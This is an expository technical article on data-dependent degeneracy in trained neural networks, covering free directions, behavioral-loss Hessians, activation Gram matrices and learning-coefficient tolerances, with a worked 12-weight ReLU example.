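# Degeneracy that comes from the data in trained neural networks

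## What a free direction in parameter space is, and how data creates one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers so that the function gives good outputs on a collection of example inputs, the training data. In most networks, one can change the weights, often many of them and by a large amount, and get exactly the same outputs. Researchers call such a network degenerate.

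Part of this degeneracy comes from the architecture, the way the network's parts connect. Every network with the same architecture has it, whatever the inputs. Another part comes from the data. If two input quantities are always equal in the data, the network can put its weight on either one and produce the same outputs. On an input where the two quantities differ, the output depends on which one the network uses.

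### Free directions

The simplest common architecture is a stack of layers, each made of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight and adds the results to get its pre-activation. A fixed nonlinear function turns this into the neuron's activation, which goes on to the next layer. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, this function is max(0, p), which leaves a positive pre-activation p unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A neuron is "on" for an input when its pre-activation is positive and "off" when it is negative. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each pre-activation. One can treat a bias as a weight on an extra activation that always equals 1.

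The N weights of a network are the coordinates of a point in an N-dimensional space called parameter space. A free direction is one along which the weights can move, at least a little, without changing the network's outputs on the chosen data. The path may curve. For example, if the output is uvx, where u and v are weights and x is the input, the output depends on the weights only through the product uv. The settings with the same nonzero product lie on a hyperbola, and the free direction at each point is the tangent to it.

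ReLU networks have a free direction of this sort at every hidden neuron (any neuron between the inputs and the outputs). If we multiply all the weights leading into the neuron by a positive number c, its activation is also multiplied by c, because max(0, cp) = c·max(0, p). If we then divide all the weights leading out of it by c, the next layer receives the same input as before. The network's outputs therefore stay the same for every input, whether or not it is in the data. A reparameterization with this property is an architecture-wide symmetry. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) proved in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* that, because of this scaling, a ReLU network with N parameters and H hidden neurons has at most N − H independent ways to change its outputs.

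The same paper shows how data creates free directions, using a network with one input x, two parameters w and b, and a single neuron that outputs max(0, wx + b). The neuron's output is the network's output, so there are no outgoing weights to rescale. At w = 1 and b = 0, the number of free directions depends only on the data. If the data consists only of x = 2, there is one free direction, because raising w by a small amount t and lowering b by 2t keeps the output at 2. If the data also includes x = 3, there are none, because the same change would raise the output at 3 by t. If all the inputs are negative, the neuron outputs 0 on all of them, and there are two free directions, because both parameters can change as long as the neuron stays off.

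The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines a data-dependent symmetry roughly as a parameter transformation that preserves the outputs on a given batch of inputs, but not necessarily on others. In its extreme example, a two-layer network's output must be preserved on only one input. One can then apply nearly any invertible change to the first layer's weights, because some choice of second-layer weights will restore the output.

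Some freedom fits neither description. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, consider a neuron in the second hidden layer or later whose incoming weights and bias are all negative. The activations that reach it are never negative, so it is off for every input, and its incoming weights are free on any data. Most other parameter settings of the same architecture lack this freedom. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) also notes that ReLU networks have symmetries beyond rescaling. Measuring freedom on one data set picks up such cases along with the data-dependent ones, and separating them requires trying other inputs.

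Bona-Pellissier and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and counted the independent directions in parameter space that change the outputs on a given set of inputs. When they searched for the largest count that any inputs could produce, it was close to the number of parameters. The count on the training and test images was lower, and it fell during training. If nearly every direction changes the output for some input, then most of the directions that leave the outputs on the digits unchanged must do so because of the digits themselves. The count can never exceed the number of inputs times the number of outputs, but that limit stays fixed during training, so it cannot explain the fall.

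### From gradients to zero eigenvalues

A short piece of calculus gives a test for finding free directions in a network with millions of weights without trying every direction.

Take one layer of weights. Write $a_j(x)$ for the activations that enter it on input $x$ (for the first layer these are the inputs themselves), and $W_{ij}$ for the weight from activation $j$ to neuron $i$ of the next layer. The pre-activations are

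$$p_i(x) = \sum_j W_{ij}\, a_j(x).$$

Let $f_k(x)$ be the network's k-th output. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the output only through the pre-activation $p_i$, and $p_i$ changes at the rate $a_j$ when $W_{ij}$ changes. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial W_{ij}} = J_{ki}(x)\, a_j(x), \qquad J_{ki}(x) = \frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial p_i}.$$

The matrix $J(x)$ is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the layer's pre-activations. The gradient of an output with respect to a weight is the activation that the weight multiplies times the entry of $J(x)$ for that output and the pre-activation the weight feeds into. For example, if the activation is 3 and the entry is 0.5, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.015. For ReLU networks, the derivatives exist whenever no pre-activation is exactly zero.

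The other ingredient is a loss, a single number that measures how far a network's outputs are from some target. Training lowers a loss whose targets are the correct answers. For counting free directions, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use one whose targets are the network's own outputs. Their behavioral loss is the average squared difference between the outputs of a changed network, with parameters $\theta$, and those of the original, with parameters $\theta^*$, over the $n$ inputs in the data $\mathcal{D}$:

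$$L_B(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta^*}(x)\rVert^2 .$$

It is zero at the original parameters, and zero at any other setting with the same outputs on the data.

Now move the parameters by a small step $\delta$. Write $g_k(x)$ for the gradient of output $k$ with respect to all N weights at once. The output changes by $g_k(x)\cdot\delta$ plus terms of order $\delta^2$. Square that, average over the data and add up over the outputs:

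$$L_B(\theta^*+\delta) = \delta^{T} M\,\delta + \text{higher-order terms}, \qquad M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\sum_k g_k(x)\,g_k(x)^{T}.$$

$M$ is the Gram matrix of the gradients. Its entry for two weights is the product of each output's derivatives with respect to those weights, averaged over the data and summed over the outputs. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is $2M$. (Bushnaq and colleagues omit the 2, which doesn't affect which eigenvalues are zero.) The Hessian of an ordinary training loss has another term, in which the network's errors multiply the second derivatives of its outputs. That term is zero here because the target is the original network's own output, so the original network has no error. The Hessian is therefore $2M$ for any network, including one that is only partly trained.

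Each eigenvalue of the Hessian gives the curvature of the loss along one direction in parameter space. An eigenvalue of zero means that the behavioral loss is flat along that direction, to second order. Since $\delta^T M \delta$ is an average of squares, it is zero only if every term is zero, that is, if $g_k(x)\cdot\delta = 0$ for every output and every input in the data. In other words, the entries of the gradient are linearly dependent across the data, and the entries of $\delta$ are the coefficients. For a change $\Delta$ to the weights of one layer alone, the factorization turns this condition into

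$$J(x)\,\Delta\,a(x) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the data.}$$

$\Delta$ converts the activations into a change in the next pre-activations, and the Jacobian maps that change to a change in the outputs. For $\Delta$ to be a free direction, either the change in the pre-activations must be zero or the Jacobian must map it to zero.

Every free direction gives a zero eigenvalue, but a zero eigenvalue does not always correspond to a free direction. In the earlier network with output uvx, both gradients are zero when u and v are zero, so both eigenvalues of the Hessian are zero. Changing either weight alone leaves the output at zero, but changing both makes it nonzero. The settings with the same output form a cross made of the lines u = 0 and v = 0, and the second derivatives do not show this shape.

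Bona-Pellissier and colleagues proved that in fully connected ReLU networks, outside a set of parameters with zero volume, the nearby settings with the same outputs on fixed inputs form a smooth surface. Its dimension is the number of parameters minus the rank of the gradients, which equals the number of zero eigenvalues. Weights picked at random will almost surely avoid the exceptions, but trained weights may not. Many training procedures include weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which pushes weights that don't affect the outputs toward zero, and the lines of the cross in the example meet where both weights are zero.

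### Where the three sources come from

The link between dependent gradients and flatness is older than the behavioral loss. In *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, Hebbar (2022) studied why some trained networks sit in flatter regions of the loss landscape than others. For a network with a single output, Hebbar called the gradient of that output on each training input the behavioral gradient. Each input typically removes one dimension from the set of weights that behave identically on the training data. With k inputs, at least N − k dimensions usually remain, and more can remain only if the behavioral gradients are linearly dependent.

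Hebbar traced this dependence to lost information. If several inputs produce identical activations at some layer, their gradients agree for every weight after that layer and can differ only for earlier weights, which makes linear dependence much more likely. A commenter under *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* pointed out that the mathematical result is a standard fact of differential geometry, and doubted that dependent gradients always indicate lost information. The doubt seems justified, because the post describes one way for dependence to arise and there may be others. Hebbar also reported that in very small networks, with about 20 parameters and 4 data points, the dimension of the solution set did not seem to predict which solution training would reach.

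Three months later, McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, wrote the Hessian of a network with perfect training loss as a matrix of inner products between features, the functions of the input that the weights multiply. Their example has the output θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos(x), so its gradient is (1, x, cos x), and each entry of the Hessian is a product of two of these functions summed over the data. A zero eigenvalue means that the network has fewer independent features than parameters. The data alone can cause this. If every x in the data is a multiple of 2π, the cosine always equals 1, and raising θ₀ while lowering θ₂ by the same amount doesn't change the output on the data. The post also proposed building such a matrix for each layer from its activations.

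What Bushnaq and colleagues added in May 2024 was a list of structures inside a network that produce the dependence. Most of them worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Their list has three entries:

- Activations in a layer can be linearly dependent. Some combination of them is then zero on every input in the data, and the weights that multiply this combination can change at will.
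- The Jacobians can span too few dimensions. Some change in the layer's pre-activations then has no effect on the outputs to first order, so weight changes that produce only this change give zero eigenvalues.
- Several ReLU neurons can be on for exactly the same inputs. As a group they then behave like a linear map that switches on and off, and one can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights.

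The motivation for such a list came from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights and activations what algorithm it carries out. Weights that can change without consequence make this harder, because an analyst may read meaning into values that are accidents of training. Researchers already had workarounds for architecture-wide symmetries, but singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that measures degeneracy by a quantity called the learning coefficient, gave reason to expect additional degeneracy in trained networks that generalize well. The hope was that a network's computational structure would be easier to see in a description that no longer depended on any of its free directions.

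The results for interpretability were disappointing. Apollo Research tested a change of coordinates that removes inconsequential directions from the activations and gradients. It made interactions between features sparser in toy models. In two small language models, it gave a slight improvement (Tinystories-1M) or none (GPT2-small), and the researchers found no modules or interpretable features in either. These results are little evidence about free directions, because a network can have them even if removing them doesn't make it easier to interpret.

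Bushnaq and colleagues call their three sources a starting point and do not expect them to account for all the degeneracy in real networks. They also expect real networks to meet the three conditions only approximately, so any count depends on a tolerance, the behavioral loss below which two networks are treated as the same.

### A small network

A network with 12 weights is enough to show all three sources at work. It takes three inputs, the last of which is always the sum of the other two: (x₁, x₂, x₁+x₂). It has three hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases. The pre-activations of the hidden neurons are

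$$p_1 = 2x_1 + x_2, \qquad p_2 = x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad p_3 = x_1 - x_2,$$

and the output is the sum of the three activations. As matrices, the weights are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & 2 & 0\\ 1 & -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

nine in the hidden layer and three in the output layer. The column of zeros in W holds the weights on the third input. They are weights like any others, free to take other values, and happen to be zero.

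The data consists of eight inputs, with (x₁, x₂) equal to ±(1, 0), ±(0, 1), ±(2, 1) and ±(1, 2).

| Input | Pre-activations | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 4 |
| (−1, 0, −1) | −2, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1, 2, −1 | 1, 2, 0 | 3 |
| (0, −1, −1) | −1, −2, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1, 3) | 5, 4, 1 | 5, 4, 1 | 10 |
| (−2, −1, −3) | −5, −4, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
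| (1, 2, 3) | 4, 5, −1 | 4, 5, 0 | 9 |
| (−1, −2, −3) | −4, −5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

No pre-activation in the table is zero, so all the derivatives exist, and a small enough change to the weights doesn't switch any neuron on or off. A weight of zero can still have a nonzero gradient. For example, the weight from the third input to neuron 1 is zero, but its gradient on the input (2, 1, 3) is 3. This is the Jacobian entry, which is 1 because the neuron is on and its outgoing weight is 1, multiplied by the third input, which is 3.

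## Choosing the data, the measure of change and the tolerance

The number of free directions in a network depends on which inputs must keep their outputs, how one measures a change in those outputs, and how large a change one ignores. Different choices can change the count by thousands for the same weights.

### How many inputs are enough

The Hessian of the behavioral loss is a sum of rank-1 terms, one for each output on each input. With n inputs and k outputs, its rank is therefore at most nk, so for a network with N parameters it has at least N − nk zero eigenvalues, whatever the network has learned. For example, with a million parameters, ten outputs and a sample of 1,000 inputs, at least 990,000 eigenvalues are zero. A larger sample might remove most of these zeros. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) similarly shows that, in most settings, the weights with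 which a network fits its training data exactly form a surface whose dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of data points.

One can check for this problem by adding inputs of the same kind and seeing whether the rank keeps growing. If it levels off well below both N and nk, the remaining zero eigenvalues probably come from the network and the kind of data, not from the sample size.

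The check can mislead. If we add the 12-weight network's inputs in the order of the table, the first four bring the rank to 3. The fifth doesn't raise it, because its gradient is twice the first input's gradient plus the third's minus the fourth's. The sixth turns every neuron off, so its gradient is zero and the rank stays at 3. Someone who stopped here would conclude that the rank had levelled off, but the seventh input raises it to 4.

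Grigsby and colleagues worked out when new inputs stop raising the rank. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and within a region no neuron switches on or off. For most parameter settings, if each input consists of n₀ numbers and the sample has n₀ + 1 points in a region that don't all lie in a common hyperplane, more points from that region don't raise the rank. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this rule would require 785 images in every region. No real data set comes close to that, so in practice researchers have to monitor the rank as they add inputs.

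In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023), Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick computed ranks for randomly initialized networks with one output, using 100 times as many random inputs as the largest possible rank. For networks of depth 4 and width 5, the share that reached that rank hardly changed with sample sizes around that size. With only twice as many inputs as the largest possible rank, they found somewhat lower ranks but the same patterns across architectures.

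Bona-Pellissier and colleagues proved a guarantee for random inputs. Let n* be the smallest number of inputs that can produce the highest rank a given network allows, and let p be the probability that one random input lands in the least likely region. With n ≥ 2n*/p inputs, the chance of missing the highest rank is at most 4/(np). However, p can be tiny in a network with many regions, and the theorem assumes that the inputs can land anywhere, which isn't true of handwritten digits.

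For digits, the same researchers compared the rank on 6,000 training images with the rank on 20,000 test images, in networks with up to 82,205 parameters. The two ranks were nearly equal up to 21,185 parameters, but in larger networks the rank on the training images was lower. The limit nk for 6,000 images and ten outputs is 60,000, so 6,000 images seem to have become too few long before that limit could restrict the rank. However, the networks had trained on the smaller set and not on the larger one, which may also have affected the ranks. Comparing 6,000 of the test images with all 20,000 would separate the effect of training from the effect of the number of images.

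The number of free directions depends on the kind of input as well as the number of inputs. In another experiment, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues added noise to the images and trained a network with 25,720 parameters at each noise level. Every network classified all its training images correctly, but the rank on those images rose with the noise and came close to the maximum at the highest levels. A count of free directions therefore describes a network on a particular distribution of inputs. A researcher studying how a language model handles computer code should measure the count using code, and should expect a different count on general text.

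### Why the behavioral loss

Measuring change by the training loss can miss changes in a network's outputs, because the loss can stay the same while they change. Suppose the correct output is 0 on each of two inputs. A network that outputs 1 and 0 has the same average squared error as one that outputs 0 and 1. If we counted every path of constant training loss as freedom, we would count a path between these two networks, even though their outputs differ on both inputs.

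The problem is worse for a network that isn't at a minimum of its training loss. Wherever the gradient of the loss is nonzero, the weights with the same loss form a surface of dimension N − 1, so all but one of the directions would count as free. Real networks are often not at a minimum. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* cites measurements in which the Hessian had a few negative eigenvalues after standard training, which cannot happen at a minimum. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) trained on modular addition, whose loss improves when some of its parts are removed.

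The behavioral loss avoids both problems, because the original weights are always at its minimum and it is zero only where the outputs on the data are unchanged. Requiring unchanged outputs is stricter than requiring equal training loss, so at a minimum of the training loss, the behavioral loss gives the same number of free directions or fewer.

Squared differences suit a network whose outputs are quantities, such as a predicted temperature. A classifier or a language model instead produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, may be more suitable for language models. If the original probabilities are $p_i$ and the logits change by small amounts $d_i$, the divergence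 is approximately

$$\tfrac12\Big[\sum_i p_i d_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i d_i\Big)^2\Big],$$

which is half the variance of the changes, weighted by the probabilities. If all the logits rise by the same amount, the variance is zero, and indeed the probabilities don't change. The squared difference of the logits would treat this as a change. Unlikely answers also count for very little. If a token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability of one in a million, raising its logit by 1 adds 1 to the squared difference but less than a millionth to the divergence.

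The two measures give nearly the same number of zero eigenvalues. KL divergence adds only those for weight changes that, on each input, shift all the logits equally. The measures can differ far more once we treat small changes as zero, because a language model has many unlikely tokens and KL divergence gives them little weight. KL divergence is therefore better for studying what the model will probably write, but poor for studying rare outputs.

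### Counting at a tolerance

Eigenvalues that are small because of the data are rarely exactly zero. Suppose the third input of the 12-weight network differed from x₁ + x₂ by a small error of size s. Weight changes whose effects used to cancel would now change the output by an amount proportional to s, and the behavioral loss by an amount proportional to s². *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) derives the same kind of law for a linear network with a weak nonlinearity added. The nonlinearity breaks symmetries of the linear network, and the eigenvalues that were zero grow at most with the square of the nonlinearity's strength. A network can therefore have many very small eigenvalues without having an exact symmetry that causes them.

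To count such directions, we need a tolerance that defines what counts as small. Singular learning theory measures how a volume changes with this tolerance. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings near the original whose loss is below a tolerance ε. Suppose that N_free of the N directions are free and that the loss grows quadratically in the others. The weights can then move a distance proportional to √ε in each of those other directions, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^((N − N_free)/2). The local learning coefficient, written λ, is this exponent in the limit of small ε. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that multiplying the tolerance by c multiplies the volume by c^λ. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) interprets λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small error must be halved.

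The learning coefficient λ also works where the Hessian gives the wrong count. In the earlier network with output uvx, both Hessian eigenvalues are zero at u = v = 0, which suggests two free directions. The volume near the cross formed by the lines u = 0 and v = 0 shrinks like √ε, apart from a logarithmic factor, so λ = 1/2. Twice that is 1, the expected number of constrained directions for two lines in a plane.

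The limit of small ε picks up only exact freedom. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a network at the end of a finite training run carries out an algorithm plus some noise, and that differences smaller than the noise should not count. They therefore keep ε finite and define

$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon\,\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\log V(\varepsilon), \qquad N_{\text{eff}}(\varepsilon) = 2\lambda_B(\varepsilon),$$

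where $\lambda_B$ is the coefficient for the behavioral loss. $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective parameter count.

Their example has a single parameter w and the loss

$$L(w) = c^2w^2 + w^4,$$

with c much smaller than 1. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴. When ε is much larger than c⁴, the quartic term dominates, the allowed interval has length of about 2ε^(1/4), and λ(ε) is about 1/4. When ε is much smaller than c⁴, the quadratic term dominates, the length is about 2ε^(1/2)/c, and λ(ε) is about 1/2. In between, if w is the positive solution of L(w) = ε, the definition gives

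$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = \frac{c^2 + w^2}{2c^2 + 4w^2}.$$

For c = 0.1, so that c⁴ = 0.0001, the values are:

| Tolerance ε | Largest allowed w | λ(ε) | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 0.0002 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Bushnaq and colleagues print the threshold as c^(1/4) and divide the small-ε volume by c², and both appear to be slips. For c = 0.1 their threshold would be 0.56, which would put the first row far inside the quadratic range, with a coefficient of about 1/2 instead of 0.26. Correcting them doesn't affect the paper's argument, but a tolerance chosen using the printed threshold will be wrong by several powers of ten.

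The definition doesn't specify how far from the original weights the volume extends, and this choice matters as much as the choice of ε. Take a single direction in which the loss is μt² at distance t, where μ is a small positive eigenvalue of the matrix M from the previous section. If t can be as large as we like, the interval where the loss stays within ε always has length 2√(ε/μ). Then λ(ε) is 1/2 at every tolerance, however small μ is, so the direction never counts as free. If we allow only distances up to R, the interval stops growing once ε exceeds μR², and λ(ε) is 0 above that tolerance. A direction therefore counts as free when μ is below ε/R². Bushnaq and colleagues use a rule of this kind, in effect with R set to about 1. They treat the weights on a combination of activations as free when the combination's root-mean-square size is below √ε, because changing these weights by about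 1 then raises the loss by only about ε.

With a fixed R, the number of small eigenvalues can differ between ReLU networks that compute the same function. If a neuron has incoming weight u and outgoing weight v and is on for the input x = 1, the nonzero eigenvalue of M is u² + v². It is 2 at u = v = 1 and about 100 at u = 10 and v = 0.1, although the two networks give the same output for every input. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues proved that this rescaling does not affect the rank, so the number of exact zeros stays the same. To make the count of small eigenvalues reliable too, one must first fix the scale of every neuron, for example by making its incoming and outgoing weights equal in size.

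### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network. The usual method, which Chen and Murfet (2025) describe in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, lets the weights wander at random around the original setting w* and records the loss. An inverse temperature β controls how strongly the walk prefers a low loss, and a constant γ controls how strongly it stays near w*. With n data points, the estimate is

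$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big[\text{average of } L(w) \text{ over the walk} - L(w^*)\big].$$

This method has a tolerance built into its settings. In a direction where the loss rises by μt², a walk that has run for long enough contributes

$$\frac{n\beta\mu}{2n\beta\mu + \gamma}$$

to the estimate. This is close to 1/2 when μ is much larger than γ/(2nβ) and close to 0 when μ is much smaller. Raising β lets the estimate pick up weaker directions, and raising γ hides them. Chen and Murfet compare the inverse temperature to a resolution dial. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that the estimates for a language model are insensitive to sufficiently weak patterns in its data.

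The built-in tolerance helps to explain the results of Lakkapragada (2025), *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, which estimated the learning coefficient λ of polynomials. A polynomial is a regular model, meaning that different coefficients always give different functions, so λ should be half the number of coefficients, or about d/2 for degree d. Lakkapragada tested twenty degrees from 1 to 1,000 with inputs drawn from [−1, 1], [−0.75, 0.75] or [−0.5, 0.5], and did ten runs for each degree and interval. Each run fitted a polynomial to 500 samples generated by another polynomial of the same degree, with coefficients between −1 and 1, and then sampled around the solution for 2,000 steps with γ = 1. The estimates were below d/2 on all three intervals, and narrower intervals gave lower estimates.

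Two distinct polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so they cannot agree on a whole interval, however short. Lakkapragada's explanation, that polynomials with different coefficients can be the same function on a restricted domain, therefore can't be right for an interval.

The sample size accounts for part of the result. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has 1,001 coefficients, and 500 samples can fix at most 500 of them, so at least 501 directions are free on the sample. λ can therefore be at most 250, about half the expected value. At degrees below 500, the tolerance is a more likely cause. On [−0.5, 0.5], x²⁰ is never larger than one millionth, so changing its coefficient by 1 has almost no effect on the output. On [−1, 1], the same change moves the output by up to 1. The sampler would miss many more directions on the narrow interval, which fits the order of the estimates.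 With a small step size, 2,000 steps may also have been too few for the walk to spread out. Repeating the experiment with several thousand samples and a range of values for β and γ would show how much each cause contributes.

Restricting the inputs can create exact freedom in a ReLU network, as it did for the single neuron with only negative inputs. The polynomial experiment is not evidence of how often this happens.

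### Where to set the cutoff

Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of ε an open problem and recommend setting it to suit the question. In the simplest case, someone who wants to replace a network with a simpler one, and can accept an average squared error of 0.01 in the outputs, can set ε to 0.01. A cutoff chosen this way can be used to compare networks that do the same task, but it doesn't show which differences are noise.

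One suggestion for choosing the tolerance ε is to train the same network several times from different random seeds and set ε to roughly the variance between the results. The reasoning is that details smaller than this vary from run to run, so they are unlikely to be part of what the network has learned. The method needs several training runs, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. It can also set ε too high. If two runs learn different algorithms for the same task, the difference between them includes structure that an interpretability researcher would want to keep.

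A gap in the spectrum would make the tolerance easier to choose, since any cutoff inside a wide gap gives the same count. The evidence for a useful gap is poor. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, found a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a set of large, separate ones that depend on the data. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017), a follow-up, compared four networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden neurons, trained on the same 1,000 MNIST images. The largest eigenvalues looked the same in all four. But these are a small fraction of the total, so a cutoff between them and the bulk would treat nearly every parameter as free, including many that affect the outputs.

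Within the bulk, the eigenvalues seem to shrink gradually. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) shows them decaying exponentially, which makes them evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) review an argument that, in models with many parameters, sensitivity to different combinations of parameters typically spreads roughly evenly over many powers of ten. Any cutoff in such a spectrum is partly arbitrary. If the eigenvalues cover ten powers of ten evenly, raising ε tenfold makes another tenth of the directions free.

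A count at one tolerance is hard to interpret by itself. It is better to plot $N_{\text{eff}}(\varepsilon)$ over a wide range of tolerances and mark the variance between seeds or the error that is acceptable in the application. If the curve is flat around that point, the exact tolerance matters little. If it is steep, the researcher should report the count with the range of tolerances they consider reasonable.

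## How linearly dependent activations free weights

In the 12-weight network, the third input is always the sum of the other two, so x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is zero on all eight inputs. Adding a multiple of (1, 1, −1) to a hidden neuron's weights therefore doesn't change its pre-activation on any of them. For example, neuron 1 has the weights (2, 1, 0). If we add 1,000 times (1, 1, −1), they become (1002, 1001, −1000), but on the input (1, 0, 1) the pre-activation is 1002 − 1000 = 2, the same as before.

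### One dependence frees one direction per neuron

Take a layer with d activations that feeds a layer of m neurons. Suppose there are fixed numbers $c_1, \dots, c_d$, not all zero, with

$$\sum_j c_j\, a_j(x) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the data.}$$

Now pick neuron i of the next layer and add $t c_j$ to each of its weights $W_{ij}$. Its new pre-activation is

$$\sum_j (W_{ij} + t c_j)\, a_j(x) = p_i(x) + t\sum_j c_j\, a_j(x) = p_i(x).$$

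The rest of the network depends on these weights only through the pre-activations, so the outputs on the data stay the same. The argument uses no derivatives and doesn't require t to be small, so the weights can move as far as we like without changing these outputs at all.

Each of the m neurons has its own weights on the d activations, so each can have its own multiple $t_i$. One dependence therefore frees m directions, as Bushnaq and colleagues show, and r independent dependences free rm.

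All these directions stay free when we move along several at once, because no pre-activation changes. Bushnaq and colleagues call free directions "interacting" if moving along one can stop another from being free, as happens at the centre of the cross in the uvx example. The directions that come from one layer's dependent activations don't interact. They also stay free if we change the weights of later layers. They can stop being free if we change the weights of earlier layers, because that can change the activations and break the dependence. This can't happen in the first layer, whose activations are the inputs.

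This freedom makes it possible to disconnect neurons from the next layer. If a₃ = a₁ + a₂ on all the data, each neuron in the next layer can add its weight on a₃ to its weights on a₁ and a₂, then set its weight on a₃ to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues do this for every linear dependence in a layer, setting m weights to zero for each one without changing the next layer's activations on the data.

### Counting dependences with the Gram matrix

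The Gram matrix of the activations finds all the dependences at once. Its entries are

$$G_{jk} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} a_j(x)\,a_k(x).$$

Like $\delta^T M\delta$ for the Hessian, $c^T G c$ is an average of squares, here of $(c\cdot a(x))^2$, so the eigenvectors of G with eigenvalue zero are exactly the dependences. The count takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the data and average the products of the layer's activations to get G.
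2. Diagonalize G.
3. Count the eigenvalues below the cutoff.
4. Multiply by the number of neurons in the next layer.

This takes much less computation than diagonalizing the Hessian. With 1,000 activations and 1,000 neurons in the next layer, the layer has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while G has a million.

If we rotate the coordinates of the layer so that they line up with the eigenvectors of G, the free weights fill whole columns of the rotated weight matrix. (Bushnaq and colleagues call them rows, but under their own formula for the pre-activations they are columns.)

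In the small network, the Gram matrix of the inputs is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1 & 2.5\\ 1 & 1.5 & 2.5\\ 2.5 & 2.5 & 5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 7.5, 0.5 and 0, with eigenvectors (1, 1, 2), (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −1). The zero eigenvalue gives each of the three hidden neurons one free direction, so three of the nine directions in the hidden layer's weight space are free.

Linear dependence gives the output layer no free directions. The pre-activations of the hidden neurons are dependent, since p₃ = p₁ − p₂, but the output weights multiply the activations, and ReLU breaks the dependence. On the input (0, 1, 1), for example, the activations are 1, 2 and 0, and 1 − 2 is not 0. The hidden activations (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1) all occur in the data and are linearly independent, so their Gram matrix has no zero eigenvalue. A count based on the pre-activations would wrongly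 add a free direction.

### Biases and subtracting the mean

If the next layer has biases, G should include the extra activation that always equals 1. Leaving it out can hide free directions. Suppose an activation equals 3 on every input. Its mean square is 9, so by itself it gives no zero eigenvalue. But raising a neuron's weight on this activation by t and lowering its bias by 3t leaves its pre-activation unchanged. In general, any linear combination of activations that is constant on the data frees one direction per neuron in a layer with biases.

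Standard software for principal component analysis subtracts the mean of each activation before it diagonalizes, so a zero eigenvalue marks a combination that is constant but not necessarily zero. For a layer with biases, this gives the correct number of exact dependences. For a layer without biases, the number may be one too high, which wrongly counts m directions as free. It can't be more than one too high, because if two combinations have nonzero constant values, some mixture of them is zero, and that mixture is already counted using G.

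For small but nonzero eigenvalues, the two methods can disagree even when the layer has biases. If an activation has mean 3 and a small variance v, subtracting the mean gives the eigenvalue v. The Gram matrix with the constant activation gives about v/10, because the nearly free direction changes the weight by 1 and the bias by −3, so its squared length is 10. The same direction can therefore have an eigenvalue above the cutoff by one method and below it by the other.

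In the small network, every input comes with its negative, so the mean is zero and subtracting it changes nothing.

### When the dependence is only approximate

Some linear dependences are exact, such as when a pixel is zero in every image, but in hidden layers the linear combination of activations is usually small rather than zero.

Let c have length 1, and let v be the mean square of $c\cdot a(x)$ over the data. This is the variance of the combination if its mean is zero, and it is the eigenvalue if c is an eigenvector of G. Moving one neuron's weights a distance t along c changes its pre-activation by $t\,c\cdot a(x)$, which has mean square $t^2 v$. If we ignore downstream sensitivity and assume that the output changes by as much as the pre-activation, the behavioral loss is also $t^2v$. It stays within the tolerance ε as long as

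$$|t| \le \sqrt{\varepsilon / v}.$$

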